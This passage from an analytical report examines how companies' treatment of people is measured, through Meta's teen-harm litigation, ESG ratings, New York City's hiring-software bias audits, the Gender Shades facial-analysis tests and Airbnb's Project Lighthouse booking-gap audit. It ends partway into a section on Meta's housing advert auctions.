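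The stronger evidence is in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, which Judge Yvonne Williams issued in October 2025. She had read four documents in which Meta researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced the combined lawsuits.

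In two of the four communications, the researchers relayed advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research into harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in court. The fourth was about a planned presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that Meta did not dispute the truth of these communications.

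The dispute was over whether Meta could keep the advice secret. Communications between a client and a lawyer are normally confidential, but not if the client is using the advice to commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Williams found probable cause to apply this exception but explicitly left open whether Meta had done anything wrong. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

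Other judges have disagreed with Williams. In January 2026 a federal judge in California decided that the exception did not apply (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). A California state court reached the same conclusion three days later. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, describes both rulings. The federal judge found that the versions of the research from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state judge held that lawyers may advise on the direction of research and on whether to publish it, provided that nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. In July the District's appeals court let Williams's order stand because it found no "clear and indisputable error", according to a U.S. Chamber of Commerce case update (2026).

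None of these rulings changes the fact that lawyers tried to influence what the researchers studied and wrote down. The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that advice on limiting legal risk is routine and cites a guide for corporate lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". If the Chamber is right, researchers at many other companies face similar pressure.

### What the Meta trials established

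In March 2026, two juries found against Meta within two days. A New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million in penalties, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she became hooked on their services as a child (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The New Mexico verdict rested on consumer protection law and on what Meta told the public about safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026).

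The Los Angeles jurors decided by ten votes to two that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, according to the ABA Journal. Meta denied the allegations. A judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta has appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

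Meta's own research counted against it. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) reports that Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said the research findings seemed to contradict the way the company portrayed itself in public. *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, made a similar complaint to a Tennessee jury in July about a large internal survey of young Instagram users.

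A larger case ended without a verdict in August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion over ten years to settle the claims of 47 states, about a week into a trial brought by four states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). If spread evenly, each year's payment would be less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue, and about 30% of the money depends on what rival companies do. Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). In October it also settled with a teenager in the middle of her trial (Claims Journal, 2026, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*).

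The trials therefore established less about harm than the sums suggest. One jury found that Meta had failed to warn of dangers it knew about, and another found that it had broken consumer protection law. Neither verdict measures how many young people Meta's products have harmed, or how badly. The verdicts also do not establish why Project Mercury ended.

A company could conclude that it should act on its researchers' findings and tell users about them, or that it should stop commissioning such research. Stopping is cheaper at first, but ignorance is not a complete defence, because negligence law also covers dangers that a company should have known about.

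The settlement reduces this problem for Meta by having outsiders do some of the measurement. An independent auditor with access to Meta's raw data will assess whether the new safety features work. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data. Meta will also give a new research foundation data from users who consent, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

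### The case for reputation

Companies have sound reasons to watch their reputations. The hiring company can measure its press tone within a day. To test whether its programme raised the interview rate for older applicants from 12 to 13 per 100, it would need two groups of roughly 17,000 older applicants each, and even then it would have only an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. Press tone and trust scores also allow comparisons between companies whose effects on people have no common unit, such as a hiring company and a social network.

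Critics can find problems that nobody inside the company thought to measure. Rakova and colleagues cite Gender Shades, an outside test of commercial facial recognition, and note that such tests have created momentum inside companies and sometimes led to product changes.

Perhaps the best argument for relying on reputation is that it helps programmes get funded. Executives decide what to fund every few months, and a team can show them a list of rivals' scandals long before a two-year outcome study is finished. Several of the organisations that Rakova and colleagues studied set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models close to launch. Without a quick and alarming argument, some programmes might never have existed.

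This is a good argument for using reputation to start a programme, but a weaker one for using it to judge whether the programme has helped anyone. Staff who rely on the argument seem to know this. Seven of the 16 people Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed wanted better ways to measure their work, and one said that a complete case needs both a number and an account of what a user experiences.

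## Do good scores mean better treatment of people?

A good score could matter to affected people in two ways. It could be accurate, so that companies with better ratings or cleaner audits treat people better. Or companies could improve how they treat people because they want a good score. These claims need separate evidence, since even a misleading rating can pressure a company into fixing something.

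Most of the evidence on accuracy concerns employees, because researchers can compare what a company writes about its workforce with the people it employs and the penalties it pays. No comparable public record exists for people rejected by a hiring tool.

### Writing about diversity

In *Diversity Washing* (2024), Baker, Larcker and colleagues compared how much US companies wrote about diversity with how diverse their workforces were. They covered nearly every listed US company from 2008 to 2021, a total of 47,334 company-years (one company in one year). They measured the writing by counting diversity-related terms in about 1.4 million regulatory filings. They measured workforce diversity as the share of US employees who were women or non-white, which the data firm Revelio Labs had estimated from names and locations in online profiles.

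Companies with more diverse staff wrote only slightly more about diversity. Having 16 percentage points more women in the workforce was associated with using less than 3.5% more diversity terms. Differences in companies' staffing explained less than 1% of the variation in how much they wrote about diversity.

Baker and colleagues then ranked all the companies each year, once by their writing and once by their staffing. They called a company a "diversity washer" if it ranked higher for writing. A company in the 80th percentile for writing and the 30th for staffing gets this label, but so does one in the 51st for writing and the 50th for staffing. About half the sample qualifies, so the label doesn't mean a company lied.

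Two major raters gave washers better ESG scores than otherwise similar companies. The advantage was about 12% at Refinitiv and 1.5% at Sustainalytics, but these percentages exaggerate the difference between the raters, because Refinitiv's scores vary widely while most of Sustainalytics' are fairly close to 54 out of 100. Measured in standard deviations, which account for that spread, the advantage was small at both raters, at 0.16 for Refinitiv and 0.12 for Sustainalytics. But ratings rose with the amount a company wrote about diversity and had no visible relation to the diversity of its staff, as one would expect if raters depend on companies' own documents.

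Washers were also more likely to incur a penalty for discrimination. Such penalties are rare, occurring in 2.6% of company-years. After allowing for size, industry and other differences, the estimate implies penalties in roughly 3.0% of company-years for washers and 2.2% for other companies.

Baker and colleagues followed staffing for three years to check whether the washers were describing plans that had yet to affect their hiring. There was no sign of the improvement that ambitious plans should have produced. The share of women and non-white people among junior staff fell by about 1.4 percentage points at washers relative to comparable companies. Across the whole workforce, the change in the first year was less than 0.1 points, and separate tests for women and for non-white staff showed no significant change.

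An important weakness of the study is that many of its results lose statistical significance when Baker and colleagues compare each company with itself over time instead of with other companies. The study therefore shows that companies which write a lot relative to their staffing differ from the rest, but not that writing more would raise a particular company's rating.

### ESG funds and broken laws

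Investment funds that call themselves responsible, or ESG (environmental, social and governance) funds, offer another test, because investors expect them to choose companies that behave well. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022), in *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, compared 147 ESG funds in the United States between 2010 and 2018 with 2,428 other funds run by the same financial institutions in the same years, so differences between institutions cannot explain the result. The companies in the ESG funds had significantly more violations of labour and environmental law, and paid more in fines, than those in the other funds.

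*Perceived Corporate Values* (Pegoraro, Rizzo and Zambrana, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. It separated the investments that ESG investors make for social reasons from those they make for profit, and used the social investments to estimate how investors perceive each company's values. After that perception improved, the company's legal risk and returns were both lower. Both studies could be right, because a fund's label covers everything it holds, including shares it bought only for profit, whereas *Perceived Corporate Values* tried to isolate the part that reflects social judgement. Investors may therefore know something about companies' conduct that a fund's label doesn't show.

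All these studies depend on imperfect measures of conduct. Baker and colleagues took their penalty data from Violation Tracker, a database run by the campaign group Good Jobs First. A violation enters such a database only after somebody has noticed it and an agency or court has acted. Suppose two companies each discriminate against 100 people, but inspectors catch one case in ten at the first and one in 50 at the second. The first will have ten violations on its record and the second two, although they behaved equally badly.

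Staffing figures show who works at a company, but not how managers treat those people or whom the company unfairly rejected. Like the previous measure, they also leave out the people affected by the company's products.

### Why raters disagree

If ESG ratings measured how companies treat people, different raters should give similar scores. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major ESG raters and found an average correlation of 0.54 between pairs of raters, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. For the social part of the ratings, the average was 0.42.

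They traced the disagreement to three sources. Differences in the topics raters cover accounted for 38% of it, differences in the weights they give those topics for 6%, and differences in how they measure the same topic for 56%. For example, one rater might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of labour disputes in court. Agreeing on a common set of weights would therefore reduce the disagreement very little.

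Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect", in which a rater that scores a company highly on one topic tends to score it highly on others. A good overall impression of the company may be influencing scores that are supposed to be separate.

The ratings disagree so much that an investor can't treat any single one as a reliable measure of conduct. Ratings that agree can also mislead, since Refinitiv and Sustainalytics both gave higher scores to the diversity washers.

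### How Local Law 144 measures bias

A legal requirement can avoid some of these problems by setting one formula for everyone. New York City did this for hiring software with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. Employers must have the software audited for bias every year, publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an information page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

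The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and a tool passes 80 of the men and 48 of the women to the next stage. The calculation has two steps:

- the selection rate is 80 ÷ 200 = 40% for men and 48 ÷ 150 = 32% for women
- the impact ratio for women is their rate divided by the highest group's rate, so 32 ÷ 40 = 0.8.

Some tools give each applicant a score instead of selecting anyone. For these tools, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median (the middle score of all applicants). They calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women.

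Under a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 doesn't impose this or any other minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still satisfy the audit requirement.

The law also leaves out age. The hypothetical hiring company from earlier sections could publish excellent ratios for sex and race while its tools kept rejecting applicants over 50.

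### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if an employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The same tool is therefore covered at an employer that gives its score 50% of the weight and an interview 30%, but not at one that weights the two equally.

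Employers make this judgement themselves, and outsiders cannot see how they make it. Lucas Wright and colleagues studied the consequences in *Null Compliance* (2024). In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and emailing the employers, the researchers had found 18 audits and 13 notices.

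The students found no public audit for about 95% of the employers, but some of these employers may not have broken the law. An employer without a public audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It might also have had an audit done and kept it private, or posted it where the students could not find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said that, to comply, it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York.

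Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but employers have a reason to withhold bad results. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a low ratio could become evidence in a more expensive discrimination case. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

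Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered a larger collection of 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This need not contradict the earlier result of nine ratios in 386, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. At that rate of 2.3%, an audit with 25 independent ratios would have about a 45% chance of including at least one below 0.8. The larger collection shows that some employers publish unfavourable results.

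### Enforcement before and after 2026

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined how well the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and the accuracy of its reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

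Complaints are a weak basis for enforcing this law because applicants rarely know how much an employer relied on its software. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025.

The city has since promised improvements, and the department has more capacity to make them. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division. Algorithmic decisions are among Levine's priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. Stricter enforcement should increase the number of published audits and make a missing audit more informative, but it would not change what an impact ratio measures.

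### What a published ratio leaves out

An impact ratio compares groups, so it can improve without anyone in the disadvantaged group gaining. In the example above, suppose the tool passes 64 of the 200 men the following year instead of 80, and still passes 48 of the 150 women. Both rates are then 32%, and the ratio for women rises from 0.8 to 1 only because 16 fewer men reach the next stage.

A ratio calculated at the median can also miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 500 white and 500 Black applicants, and 260 of the white applicants and 240 of the Black applicants score above the median. The published ratio, the only one the law requires, is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, of whom 70 are white and 30 are Black, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

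Some audits contain little or no information about the employer that posts them. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers set different cut-offs. Gerchick and colleagues found audits from JetBlue, Pfizer and two other employers that seemed to repeat results from the same analyses. Auditors may also use test data if there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports were based on test data. In one audit, applicants' scores came from a random-number function, so the results could not show how the tool treats people.

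Missing data can also change the result. Applicants often decline to give their sex or race, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the gaps could move each ratio. If *s* people in a group were selected out of *n* who applied, and another *x* applicants gave no information, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

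*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

The range assumes that all the missing applicants belong to the one group. The lower end applies if the tool rejected them all, and the upper end applies if it selected them all.

For the women in the first example, *s* is 48 and *n* is 150. Suppose another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be as low as 24% (none of the 50 selected) or as high as 49% (all selected). With the men's rate still at 40%, the impact ratio could be from 0.6 to about 1.2. Among audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this kind of extreme assumption. That share was 28% under the assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others.

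Even a perfect ratio would cover only one stage of hiring, and recruiters or another tool may reject applicants at other stages. The audits also do not show what would have happened without the law. Of the 25 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 had a counterpart for 2024, and these often used data from different periods. The audits therefore cannot show whether applicants have fared better since the law took effect.

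### The charge of audit-washing

Critics call it "audit-washing" when a company uses a weak audit to make a questionable product or practice look acceptable. Some audits under Local Law 144 are plausible examples. One vendor wrote that its audit had made sure its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not say how many people were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where most applicants' sex or race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

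The charge is harder to prove than these examples suggest, because it implies an intention to mislead. Employers can leave out small groups, pool data and report rates above the median while following the rules, and in those cases the fault lies largely with the rules. The vendor's claim is different, because the law did not require the vendor to say its product was free of bias.

### When public criticism changes a product

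A signal that is a poor measure of how companies treat people could still lead them to treat people better, possibly by affecting investment. Pegoraro and colleagues found that flows into ESG funds respond strongly when companies in those funds get into legal trouble. That gives companies a reason to avoid legal trouble, but it doesn't show that they treat people better as a result.

According to HR Grapevine's *US companies are 'DEI-washing' after public controversies, research finds* (2025), academics at four US universities found that companies recruited more diverse staff after controversies over diversity, but that the effects were small and largely superficial.

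The best evidence that reputation can change a product comes from facial analysis. *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed whether a face was a man's or a woman's. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made the most mistakes on women with darker skin and very few on men with lighter skin. The published results named the companies.

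Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They used the same photographs and added systems from Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
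| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The three named companies improved within about 16 months, most of all on the group that the first study had highlighted. In 2018 they also did better than the two companies that had not been criticised. This pattern fits the idea that publicity caused the improvement. Microsoft announced that summer that it had expanded its training data to reduce errors on darker skin.

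Three things weaken the comparison. Amazon and Kairos have no results for 2017, so they may also have been improving. The named companies had the most room to improve their accuracy on darker-skinned women, and might have improved anyway as the technology advanced. IBM's error rate in 2018 was not far below Kairos's, so the contrast depends mainly on Microsoft and Face++.

A more serious objection is that the companies may have repaired only what the researchers tested. The companies knew the task, the groups and the type of photograph, and the second test used the same pictures as the first. Those pictures were official portraits of politicians, which are much clearer than images from a security camera. The task was also to guess someone's sex, not to identify them, and a mistaken identification can lead the police to arrest the wrong person. When the US National Institute of Standards and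 Technology tested 189 face-matching algorithms in 2019, it found that many falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. This shows that a much-publicised improvement in one task had not solved the problem in a closely related one, but the test covered the wider industry, so it doesn't prove that the named companies made a narrow repair.

*Gender Shades* did more than most reputational pressure can, because it gave each company an error rate for a specific group, and outsiders could repeat the test to see whether the rate had fallen. The problem was also fairly easy to fix, because a company can retrain software much faster than it can change its workforce.

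These error rates are now out of date. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its feature for guessing a person's sex.

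## Outcome audits by the company: Airbnb's booking gap

Outsiders could repeat the *Gender Shades* test because anyone could send photographs to the products, but most outcomes appear only in a company's own records. Airbnb, a website where hosts rent out homes, has used its records to compare how often guests of different races get the bookings they request. It has published results from this work, called Project Lighthouse, for 2021 and 2023. The project is an outcome audit of later effects because it counts the bookings people get.

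### The complaints and the first audit

By 2016 Black travellers were using the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack to describe hosts who had turned them away. Their complaints were supported by a 2015 field test in which Harvard researchers sent hosts about 6,400 requests from fake accounts. Hosts were 16% less likely to accept a guest whose name sounded African American than one with the same profile and a name that sounded white (Bove, 2022, *Your ability to successfully book an Airbnb has a lot to do*).

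Airbnb commissioned a civil-rights audit. *Airbnb's Work to Fight Discrimination and Build Inclusion* (Murphy, 2016) presents the audit with a list of policy changes. The company formed a permanent anti-discrimination team and made every user agree to treat others without bias. It also promoted Instant Book, which lets guests who meet a host's conditions book without the host's approval. In 2018 it began hiding a guest's photo from the host until the host had accepted the booking request.

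At first Airbnb could report mainly on enforcement. According to Airbnb (2022), it had removed or turned away more than 2.5 million people who would not agree to its rule against bias, and it suspended nearly 4,000 accounts for discrimination in 2022. But a host can agree to the rule and still reject Black guests. Airbnb therefore had to compare how often guests of each race succeeded in booking, preferably without keeping a list of customers and their races.

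### The outcome and the coding of race

The published results use the booking success rate, the share of reservation requests that end in a confirmed booking after the guest clicks "Reserve". It covers both Instant Book requests and those that need a host's approval. A request counts as a failure if the host refuses it or never answers.

Hosts who discriminate act on the race they think a guest is, so Airbnb measures perceived race instead of asking guests their race. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which Airbnb first published in 2020. People at an outside research partner look at a guest's first name and profile photo and record the race they perceive.

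Airbnb ruled out software for this step. It wanted more advice from civil-rights and privacy groups before using facial analysis, and in its early tests, methods without photos, such as guessing from surname and address, were too inaccurate.

The coders see the guest's photo, which hosts no longer see before they decide. If a Black guest is called Sarah, the coders will probably record her as Black, but a host who sees only her name may assume she is white. Coding from the photo is therefore a good way to find out whether Black guests fare worse, but it is poorly suited to measuring how hosts react to a name.

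Coders can also assign guests to the wrong group, which usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose the true success rates are 91% for Black guests and 94% for white guests. If one in ten guests recorded in each group belongs to the other, the measured rates will be 91.3% and 93.7%, and the 3-point gap will appear to be 2.4 points. Basu and colleagues left the accuracy of the coding to later research.

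### Measuring race without storing it against names

A list of customers by race could do serious harm if it leaked or an employee misused it. Airbnb's system keeps race separate from names and accounts in four steps:

1. Airbnb counts how many of each guest's requests hosts accepted and declined, then blurs the counts so that several guests share each combination.
2. It gives each guest a random number and sends the research partner the numbers, first names and photos in an encrypted file that only the partner can open.
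3. The partner returns a list of random numbers and perceived races.
4. Airbnb matches the races to the blurred counts, changes a few of the races for extra protection and deletes the random numbers.

The blurring gives the data "*k*-anonymity", which means that each row matches at least *k* − 1 others in everything except race. The changes in the last step make the data "*p*-sensitive", which means that each group of matching rows contains at least *p* different races. The table adapts an example from Basu and colleagues in which *k* and *p* are both 2.

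| Guest | Requests accepted and declined | After blurring | Race the coders recorded | Race Airbnb stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1.5 | White | White |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1.5 | White | Black |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | White | White |
| 4 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | Black | Black |
| 5 | 11 and 1 | Row removed | None | None |

Guests 1 and 2 differ only in their declined requests, so Airbnb replaces both values with the average, 1.5. Guest 5 has far more acceptances than any other guest, so Airbnb removes that row. Each remaining row now matches one other.

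That alone would not protect guest 1. An employee who knew guest 1's booking history could find the matching pair, see that both guests were white and so learn guest 1's race. Airbnb therefore picks one of the two at random and changes that guest's stored race, so the employee can no longer tell which race is guest 1's.

For real data, Basu and colleagues chose *k* = 5 and *p* = 2. They ran simulations with between 150,000 and 600,000 requests to see how much these settings would reduce accuracy. The smallest effect that a product test could reliably detect rose by up to 20%. In one set of simulations, a true one-point narrowing of the gap was measured as 0.97 points on average. In most simulations with *k* ≥ 5, fewer than 1% of the rows were in sets with only one race, so few rows needed a false race. Airbnb can make up for most of the lost precision by using more data.

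Staff at the research partner still see names, photos and perceived races together, and could match the photos to public ones online. Basu and colleagues rated this threat highly likely, with medium impact, and were studying ways to disguise the faces. Guests and hosts can opt out of the project, but fewer than 1% had done so by the end of 2022.

### The first result and what Airbnb changed

In a random sample of 750,000 requests made in 2021, Airbnb found a booking success rate of 91.4% for guests perceived as Black and 94.1% for guests perceived as white. The rates for guests perceived as Asian, Latino or other were between 93.2% and 93.4%. Chance is unlikely to explain the 2.7-point gap. Even if only one request in 20 came from a guest perceived as Black, random variation would rarely move that group's rate by more than about 0.3 points.

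The overall rate also understates the problem for guests who need a host's approval. In a separate sample of a million requests from 2021, Black guests made about 61% of their reservations through Instant Book, and the other groups made 62% to 63%. If every Instant Book request succeeded, all 8.6 failures per 100 requests from Black guests would be among the 39 that needed approval, a failure rate of about 22%. The same calculation for white guests gives about 16%.

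Airbnb used the data to examine the causes of the gap. Hiding photos, the most obvious remedy, had narrowed it by less than half a percentage point, about a fifth of the gap at the time. Hosts could still see first names, and Airbnb said it would look into showing initials instead.

Reviews were another barrier. Many hosts offered Instant Book only to guests who had at least one review and no bad ones. Black and Latino guests were more likely to be first-time users, and less likely to have reviews even when they had used Airbnb before. In November 2022 Airbnb replaced this condition with one that did not require a review. Guests could meet it if they had travelled with Airbnb before, had verified their identity and had no recent record of trouble. Airbnb estimated that the change would let at least 5 million more people use Instant Book.

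Equal use of Instant Book would have closed only part of the gap. If Black guests had used it as often as the group that used it most, and hosts had refused or ignored the same share of their other requests, their success rate would have risen by about half a percentage point. Most of the gap arose when hosts decided whether to accept requests, and reviews can affect those decisions too.

Airbnb also changed that stage by making it easier for people travelling together to receive reviews even if only one had booked, and by displaying waiting requests more prominently so that hosts would leave fewer unanswered.

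### Two ways to read the improvement

Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) repeats the measurement with 2023 data. The failure rates and the last row of the table are calculated from the published success rates.

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, Black guests | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Success rate, white guests | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap in success rates | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
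| Failure rate, Black guests | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Failure rate, white guests | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Black failure rate ÷ white failure rate | 1.46 | 1.37 |

Airbnb emphasises the absolute gap, which almost halved, but the relative gap shrank much less. A Black guest's booking request was 46% more likely to fail than a white guest's in 2021, and 37% more likely in 2023.

The two readings differ because failures became rarer for everyone. White guests' failure rate fell by 36%. If Black guests' rate had fallen by the same proportion, it would have been 5.5% in 2023 and the gap would have been 1.7 points. So about three-quarters of the narrowing would have happened even if the relative gap had not changed, and the rest reflects a faster improvement for Black guests.

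The absolute gap better shows how many people are affected, while the relative gap better shows how unequally the remaining failures fall. The absolute gap between Black and white guests fell from 27 failures per 1,000 requests in 2021 to 14 in 2023. The relative gap for Asian and Latino guests hardly changed, with their requests about 1.1 times as likely to fail as white guests' requests in both years.

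A third calculation, the impact ratio that New York requires for hiring software, would have hidden the problem almost entirely. The ratio for Black guests in 2021 would have been 0.97, far above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule of thumb. When nearly everyone succeeds, a ratio of success rates stays close to 1 even if one group fails much more often.

Airbnb published the success rates, so readers can calculate all of these figures. They can also see that Black guests had 34 fewer failures per 1,000 requests than two years earlier, which a gap or ratio alone would not have shown.

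### What caused the rise, and what the rates leave out

The booking success rate rose for every group, including by 2.1 points for white guests, so at least part of the cause helped everyone. That could have been the clearer display of waiting requests, or something outside the programme, such as hosts with emptier calendars accepting more guests. Airbnb attributes the improvement to "a number of factors", including its own changes. It believes that changes informed by Project Lighthouse supported hundreds of thousands of US bookings over two years, but does not show how it reached that estimate. Controlled tests of each change could separate the causes, and Basu and colleagues designed the system with such tests in mind, but the update reports none for the changes made after 2021.

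The gap should not be read as a measure of hosts' prejudice, because real guests also differ in their reviews, their experience of the site and the homes they choose. The Harvard test could isolate the effect of a name because it used otherwise identical profiles. A gap that comes from missing reviews still puts guests at a disadvantage, and Airbnb can reduce it by changing its own rules.

People who never make a request do not appear in the data. A Black traveller who expects refusals may request only Instant Book homes, or stay at a hotel. When such travellers avoid requests that hosts would probably refuse, the success rate can rise even as they have fewer homes to choose from.

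The rates also cover only "eligible" guests in the United States. The 2024 update does not define "eligible", so it is unclear whether the rates include people whom Airbnb's software blocks from booking. In *Supplemental Letter*, written for the privacy group EPIC in August 2022, Davisson and Winters asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate one such system, Airbnb's "anti-party technology". They wanted the commission to require published, independent tests of the system's accuracy and its effects on civil rights.

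Counting requests instead of people also hides some of the burden. A guest who is refused three times before finding a home adds three failures and one success to the data. The rate does not show how long the search took or whether the guest ended up with a worse or more expensive home.

A booking also does not guarantee equal treatment afterwards. Hosts see the guest's photo once they have accepted, and could then cancel or be hostile during the stay. Airbnb found that hiding photos until acceptance did not increase cancellations by hosts. But the 2024 update includes no figures by race for cancellations or for hosts' treatment of guests during the stay.

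### Who could check the figures

Several outsiders examined the method before Airbnb used it. Basu and colleagues thank reviewers from Harvard's Data Privacy Lab, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cathy O'Neil's algorithm-auditing firm and other organisations. Civil-rights groups including Color Of Change and the NAACP advised on the project. Murphy wrote an approving foreword to the 2024 update, but by then she had worked with Airbnb for eight years, including as a senior adviser.

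Reviewing Airbnb's method does not verify its results. The research partner sees names and photos but not booking records, so it cannot calculate the success rates. The 2024 update does not mention anyone outside Airbnb recalculating them. It also gives no sample size or margin of error for 2023, so readers cannot tell whether the small fall in the relative gap is more than chance. Airbnb's website says the update includes its "complete data set", but the update contains only ten success rates, one for each of five groups in each of two years.

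Privacy protection also makes the results harder to check. Under the published design, Airbnb automatically deletes the combined data on bookings and race after 30 days. An auditor could later rerun the process on old booking records, with new coding of names and photos, but could not check the original rows. Readers can do little more than compare Airbnb's own documents. For example, Airbnb's 2022 online announcement gives Latino guests a success rate of 94.4%, while the full report gives 93.4%, so the higher figure is probably a mistake.

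Airbnb has since opened more of its method to inspection. *Project Lighthouse Anonymize* (Bloomston, 2026) provides the anonymisation code under an open licence, so other companies can use it and outsiders can look for faults. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) explains how Airbnb now checks whether the blurred data is still accurate enough to measure a wider range of gaps. One check is the correlation between the original and blurred numbers, which in the small example above is a perfect 1 for accepted requests but 0.58 for declined ones.

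The published rates lag behind the method. In September 2026, Airbnb's *Fighting discrimination and making travel more open to all* (2024) still presented the 2024 update as the latest, with rates ending in 2023.

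## Outcome audits from outside: Meta's housing adverts

Only Airbnb's own records show its booking gap, so outsiders largely have to trust its figures. Adverts on Facebook are easier to test, because anyone can buy one and Meta gives every buyer a breakdown of who saw it by age, sex and area. Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Southern California used this to test a system that Meta had built to settle a discrimination case. A consulting firm was already checking the system with data from Meta, and confirmed that Meta was meeting the settlement's targets. The researchers compared adverts with and without the system and found that it reduced the imbalance, but that on average the adverts reached fewer people at a higher cost per person.

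### How an auction can skew an advert

A landlord who advertises on Facebook chooses an audience, such as adults in one city, but Meta decides which of those adults see the advert. Whenever there is space to show a user an advert, Meta holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The advert with the highest total value wins:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

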